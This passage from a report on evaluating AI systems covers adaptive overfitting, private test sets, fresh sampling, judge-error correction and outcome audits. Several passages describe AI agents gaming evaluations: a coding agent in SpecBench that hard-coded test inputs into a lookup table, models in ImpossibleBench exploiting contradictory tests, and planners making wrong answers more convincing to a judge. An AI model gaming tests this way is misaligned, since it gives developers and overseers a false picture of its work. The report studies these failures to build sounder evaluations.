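and for large budgets √B can replace B, apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of plans can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, and the number of overfitted ones almost with its square.

To test the method, Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier can be more than 50% accurate on new data. They used half the records for training and held out the rest. An imaginary analyst keeps the attributes whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both halves and exceeds one standard error in each. The analyst then predicts the label by a vote among up to 500 of these attributes.

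The classifier's reported accuracy on an ordinary held-out set was over 63%. This figure can be estimated in a similar way to the majority vote's accuracy on the leaderboard. About 500 attributes pass both checks by luck, and their held-out correlations average about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015. Together, they predict the held-out labels with an accuracy of about Φ(√500 × 0.015) ≈ 63%.

When the analyst had to check the correlations through Thresholdout, with T set to 0.04, the classifier hardly overfitted the held-out data. The reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to four points, because the evaluator repeats the training figure whenever the training and held-out figures are within four points of each other. In a second experiment, 20 attributes were genuinely related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

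The experiment used much less noise than the proof requires. With the theorem's constants and a budget of ten, Thresholdout needs about 69 million held-out items to keep 1,000 answers within five points with 95% confidence. Testing each of the 1,000 plans on its own fresh items would take only 2.1 million in total. Thresholdout needs fewer items than fresh testing when there are far more plans. For a million plans, it needs about 112 million, compared with 3.5 billion for fresh testing.

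Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, report the same pattern for worst-case guarantees of this kind, even after tightening them. Their alternative, Guess and Check, lets any method guess an answer and a margin of error, then checks the guess on held-out data. A correct guess reveals almost nothing, while a wrong one reveals a rounded held-out score and makes later checks stricter. In their tests, this gave guarantees orders of magnitude better than the worst-case ones, because ordinary planners rarely ask the most damaging questions.

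### Four things to keep secret

A query limit restricts what a planner can learn by querying the evaluator, but the planner may already have information about it. The evaluator's owner can try to keep four things secret.

If the *test items* are secret, a planner can't memorise the answers. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites researchers who wrote new questions to match GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Some model families were up to 13% less accurate on the new questions.

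The second secret is the evaluator's *parameters*, the numbers that determine a learned model's scores. Anyone who has them can run a private copy and score as many plans as they like, so a limit on queries to the original has no effect.

Public training data can reveal a lot about a model even when its parameters are secret, because a second model trained on the same data tends to make similar mistakes, as the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues did.

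Finally, the owner can hide the evaluator's *existence*. A planner that doesn't know about a second evaluator has no reason to adapt to it. But this secret is hard to keep if the verdicts have visible consequences, because a planner whose high-scoring plans keep getting rejected can infer that something else is judging them. Each rejection then counts against the budget of bits just as an official verdict does. Recording the hidden evaluator's scores without acting on them reveals nothing to the planner, but it also gives no protection from bad plans in the meantime.

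### Errors that a planner can predict without asking

The counting argument starts from β, the chance that a plan fixed in advance gets a misleading score. When the error comes from sampling noise, β is tiny if the test is large. But a plan that the evaluator systematically overrates gets a misleading score on practically every draw of test items. Its β is close to 1, so reducing the number of earlier answers to zero doesn't help.

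Suppose the people who wrote a secret 4,000-item test made a common mistake that left the answer key wrong on 10% of the items. A planner that learned the same mistake elsewhere gets credit for about 400 wrong answers the first time it takes the test, so its score is ten percentage points too high even though it has never queried the test or seen an item. A planner that answers these items correctly loses credit for them and scores ten points too low.

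The formula still correctly gives a possible error of 2.1 points in this case, but that error is relative to the average score that the same authors' answer keys would give over all the items they might write. The Ladder, Thresholdout and SparseValidate have the same limitation. They protect a score from the luck of which items are in the test, but they do not make the evaluator's standard more accurate.

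A planner trained against a similar judge can already predict many of a secret judge's errors, so secrecy protects only against errors that the two judges don't share.

### Private test sets in 2025 and 2026

Organisations that test AI systems now use several of these measures together. Under its published policy, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the puzzle contest mentioned earlier, keeps two sets of tasks from the public. The private set decides its contest, and only a few trusted parties have access to it. Commercial models are tested on the "semi-private" set, because ARC Prize has to send the tasks to the companies' servers. The companies must agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

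ARC Prize bases each result on a single run that costs at most $10,000, although it may test a model at several reasoning levels. It tells companies not to expect repeated evaluations that they could use for development. It also switches off web search during tests, because a search could send the tasks to outside websites.

The ARC Prize contest allows more queries. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries, or about ten per team, and the best scored 24% on the private set. For the 2026 contest, ARC Prize requires teams to publish their solutions before they receive official private scores, so a team can't use those scores to decide which solution to publish.

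ARC Prize compares scores on public and semi-private tasks to detect leaks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked too. For solutions submitted by outsiders, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the two scores differ by no more than 3 points on the second version of the benchmark, or 15 on the third, whose public tasks are harder. With a 15-point margin, the check could miss substantial overfitting.

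*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, publishes some of its questions, keeps others secret for the leaderboard and holds 672 in reserve in case the secret ones leak. Across 13 models, the public and secret scores differed by at most 0.16 points, so a new model that does far better on the public questions has probably trained on them. This check would not show whether a developer had adapted to repeated scores on the secret questions.

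Other projects differ in how much they publish. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, keeps only the live items secret and releases its methods, results and some sample items that were never part of the test. *QuArch* (2025), on computer architecture, gives registered users most of its questions with encrypted answers, but its leaderboard also requires a test on questions that nobody outside the project sees.

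A private test may still be available to a company whose models it evaluates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, created the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 questions it commissioned and has the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them. On the forum page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI added that a verbal agreement forbids OpenAI to train on them. The 50 withheld questions allow only a rough independent check, because the score of a model that solves about half of them has a standard error of 7 percentage points. A modest advantage on the other questions would therefore be hard to detect.

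Cruz and Aji propose a stricter arrangement, modelled on school olympiads. Developers submit their finished systems before anyone outside the organising committee knows the tasks, or even what kinds to expect. The organisers publish a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint of the encrypted tasks, so anyone can later confirm the tasks didn't change. They run every system under the same conditions, then release everything.

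In terms of the counting argument, the planner has received zero bits about the items when its score arrives. Freezing one system also removes the advantage of testing many versions privately. Cruz and Aji cite up to 27 privately tested versions of a model on Chatbot Arena. But the organisers need new tasks for every round.

### What secrecy and limits cost

The first drawback is that developers get less feedback. With a step of five points, the Ladder doesn't show a real gain of three points until further progress takes the total past five. A developer who can't tell which changes helped may abandon good ideas. SparseValidate gives even less guidance, and a sealed exam gives none until it is over.

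Secrecy also reduces outside scrutiny, so mistakes in the test can last longer. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Only twelve of the remaining 338 problems are public, so outsiders had little chance to find these errors.

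Public tests contain errors too, but other people can correct them. Cruz and Aji describe a cleaned version of GSM8K, the public mathematics test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the cleaned version.

The third drawback is that developers can hardly contest a result without seeing the test items behind it. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) objects that private benchmarks depend on a fully trusted third party, which is often unrealistic, and that nobody can guarantee the process is transparent or reproducible. ARC Prize's outside academic panel reviews the policy, not each result. ARC Prize also doesn't average over several runs, so the score from an unlucky run can stand as the official one.

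Publishing the items after the test lets developers check the verdict and outsiders look for errors, but the items can no longer be used as a secret test. An organiser who already replaces the items every year loses little by publishing the old ones.

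## What can be guaranteed when the planner adapts?

Secrecy and query limits slow the leak of information about a fixed set of test items. A decision maker can prevent the leak by waiting until the planner commits to a final plan, then drawing fresh items at random and scoring the plan on them. The resulting guarantee holds however the planner found the plan, even if the planner knows exactly how the evaluator works.

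### Commit first, then sample

Let S be the plan's average score over all the items that could come up. If the scores on n fresh items are independent and lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality their average differs from S by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) holds one classifier fixed while the test items vary. An adaptive planner's plan is fixed in the same way if the planner commits to it before the items are drawn, because the items cannot have influenced it.

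Setting the limit to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln 40 / (2ε²).

A margin of 0.05 therefore takes 738 items, and halving the margin takes four times as many. The formula doesn't depend on how many plans were tried or how many queries were made earlier. In the coin-toss leaderboard, the majority vote that scored 57% on the reused items would score about 50% on fresh ones.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread of scores, so it often requires more items than necessary. If a plan passes about half of its items, the usual normal approximation gives the same margin with 385 items. If it passes 59 out of 59, an exact calculation gives 95% confidence that its true pass rate is above 95%.

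The decision maker should fix n in advance or use a rule that allows for repeated looks at the results. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) simulated a procedure that picks the best of eight candidates and tests it on fresh pass-or-fail items. When the candidate's true pass rate was 89.9%, just below the required level, an ordinary test, repeated as the results came in, wrongly approved it in 190 of 1,000 runs. Two rules that allow for repeated looks never approved it. For a candidate with a 98% pass rate, the median number of items before approval was 240 with an exact rule and 1,461 with one based on Hoeffding's inequality.

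### The conditions

The commitment must cover everything that can change the plan's behaviour, including its instructions and stored memory. The planner must also be unable to predict which test items will be drawn. If it fails and tries again, the test needs new items, and the risk of a misleading result accumulates. With a 5% risk per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten results falls outside the margin is up to 40%. Keeping the total risk across all ten attempts at 5% takes 1,199 items per attempt.

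The test items must represent real use. If 10% of real cases are of a kind that the test pool lacks, the plan's average score in use can differ from its average over the pool by up to 0.10, so the margin grows from 0.05 to 0.15. Related items also carry less information than independent ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated eight equally good systems on 400 programming tasks from 40 code repositories. Treating all the tasks as independent produced a false difference between systems in 18.8% of runs. Treating each repository as one unit reduced this to 3.5%.

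Finally, the plan must behave the same way in the test as in use. One coding agent in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a set of 30 large programming tasks, produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the test inputs it had seen. Fresh inputs expose a lookup table, but not a program that responds to something all test inputs share and real ones lack, such as placeholder file names. The safest remedy is to draw the items from work the plan has already done in real use, so there is no separate test for it to react to.

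### An error that every item shares

S is the average score that this evaluator would give, which may differ from the true value. As with the faulty answer key in the previous section, fresh items do not remove an error that the evaluator repeats. Detecting that error requires a measured outcome or a judge that does not make the same mistake.

Measuring the evaluator's error rates once and correcting for them is not enough if the planner can change those rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains the standard correction. If a judge accepts a share s of correct answers and a share a of wrong ones, and accepts a share q of all answers, then

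true share correct = (q − a) / (s − a).

Take s = 0.9 and a = 0.3. When half the answers are correct, the judge accepts 60% of all answers, and the formula gives the right figure of 50%. Suppose a planner then learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead of 30%. The judge now accepts 75% of all answers and the formula gives 75%, although half are still wrong. Having the judge score more answers doesn't correct this error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that even when the error rates stay the same, more judged answers cannot remove the uncertainty from estimating s and a with a limited number of human labels.

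A judge's error rates can shift even when no agent is deliberately exploiting it. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. In their own partly simulated comparison of four agents, applying the same pair of error rates to every agent produced biases of up to 0.245. With random human checks of each agent's work, the largest bias was below 0.003.

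### A small outcome audit

Suppose a company has accepted 5,000 plans with an average score of 0.82, and outcomes can be measured on the same scale from 0 to 1. It can audit them as follows:

1. It freezes the list of accepted plans and their scores.
2. It draws 200 plans at random.
3. It measures the outcome of each one.
4. It subtracts the average outcome from the average score.

If the sampled plans have an average outcome of 0.70, the estimated overstatement is 0.12. The company already knows all 5,000 scores, so only the average outcome over all the plans is uncertain. By the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, the company can be 95% confident that this average is at most √(ln 20 / 400), or 0.087, below the sample's, and so that its plans are overrated by at most 0.207 on average. If the gaps between score and outcome have an SD of 0.3, and the sampled plans also have an average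 score of 0.82, the normal approximation lowers this limit to 0.155.

The limit holds whatever planner proposed the plans, but it covers only these 5,000 plans. If the planner changes afterwards, its new plans need a new audit. The limit also applies only to an average. If a fault ruins 1% of the plans, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of the ruined plans.

The company can get a more precise estimate from the same number of audits by predicting every plan's outcome from its score, averaging the predictions, and adding the average of outcome minus prediction in the audited sample. This is *prediction-powered inference*, one of the two main ways of correcting judge scores that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The company may also audit doubtful plans more often, as long as every plan has a known chance of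 selection above zero and each difference is divided by that chance. Ameur and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because the auditor controls the random draw.

Some recent audits have found large overstatements. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four open-source maintainers review 296 AI-written code changes, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. Even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. The adjustment mattered because the maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. Acceptance was 35 percentage points below the automated score before the adjustment and 24 points below it afterwards.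 Human contributors can usually revise their work after feedback, but the AI systems had no chance to do so.

An audit can also support a choice. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) used 100 human labels to correct a judge's ranking of three versions of a production system. A randomised test on customers then confirmed the ranking, with a gain of about 4% in daily sales.

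The planner can also be trained on audit results. Wang and colleagues replaced the scores of randomly chosen answers with those of better reward models and subtracted a penalty if the original score had been much too high. They kept the audit rate times the penalty constant. Audit scores used in training are no longer held out, so they measured success with separate judges. The judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 71.4% of the time with 20% of answers audited, 67.2% with 2% audited and penalties ten times as large, and 66.6% with no audits. Random audits have no threshold that answers can stay just below. When the audits instead targeted answers on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount, slightly more answers than expected fell just below that amount, though this may be chance.

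### Signs that a correction has failed

One sign is that adopted plans keep falling short of their corrected forecasts. The calibration check described earlier can detect this by comparing past winners' corrected scores with their true values. In the running example, fifty winners give a standard error of 0.10, so the check would detect an average overstatement of 0.25 about 80% of the time.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran such a check on several versions of a language model. They calibrated a cheap judge on one version and tested the calibration on four others, using a stronger model's ratings as the truth. The calibration passed on three. The calibrated judge overrated the fourth, which they had designed to give confusing answers, by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend 50 to 200 labels for each version. These labels must be new, because a correction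 fitted and checked on the same labels can appear to have no error left. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) notes this problem for one common method.

Errors can cancel to give an average of zero, for example if the correction overrates the highest-scoring plans and underrates the rest. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking ten score bands separately. The check also misses any error that the outcome measure shares with the evaluator, and if outcomes arrive slowly, the planner may have changed by then.

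The gap between selection scores and held-out scores can give an earlier warning if it widens with search effort more than it would for a planner that doesn't adapt. In the running example, where the planner doesn't adapt, the gap grows from 1.77 with 100 plans to 2.29 with 1,000 and 2.72 with 10,000. Wahi suggests also subtracting the gap that existed before optimisation, so that a constant difference between the two evaluators does not count as exploitation.

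In SpecBench, the agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. Nearly all agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores did not disappear with more search, and it grew for several combinations of agent and search method. This growth is better evidence of exploitation than the gap's size, because combining features may be harder than using them one at a time.

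The decision maker should measure the gap at the search effort that will be used. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) tested a way to predict how much a search improves human ratings when the answers depart only slightly from their original distribution. Best-of-N usually left the tested range as soon as N reached 2.

A result from Aouad and colleagues can be used to detect some overstatement without held-out scores. If true values are normal with SD s, a search that moves the distribution of plans by a KL divergence of K can raise the average true value by at most s√(2K). For the best of 100 plans, K is at most ln 100 − 0.99, or 3.62, so with s = 1, as in the running example, the true gain is at most 2.69. The winner in that example scores 3.55 on average, so at least 0.86 of its score must be overstatement; the actual overstatement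 is 1.77. For a planner that moves far from the original distribution, the limit is too loose to be much use.

A steady gap is not proof of safety, because the planner may be exploiting a flaw that both evaluators share.

Comparing planners of different strength gives another sign. If winners from stronger planners fall further short of their corrected forecasts than winners from weaker ones, the stronger planners may be finding errors that the correction doesn't cover. Published evidence on whether stronger models exploit evaluators more is mixed:

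- *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. More capable models generally did this more often, and GPT-5 did so in 54% of one set of tasks. But newer Claude models did it less than an older one.
- Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests for stronger models.
- In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), weaker models took shortcuts more often when they could not solve a science or mathematics problem properly, but the shortcuts of stronger models more often earned credit.
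- In METR's study, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best of their time, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

These results don't all measure the same thing. A stronger model can take fewer shortcuts and still benefit more from each one. Comparisons between planners should therefore use the average overstatement at the same search effort, with error rates estimated separately for each planner. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise warns against sharing one calibration between models without justification.

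The sign can also be a false alarm. If a stronger planner's plans are all good, their true values differ less, so more of the winner's lead is luck. In the running example, halving the SD of the true values raises the raw overstatement from 1.77 to 2.24 without any adaptation. Fitting a prior to each planner separately corrects for this. Equal disappointment does not rule out exploitation, because the weaker planner may already exploit the same flaw.
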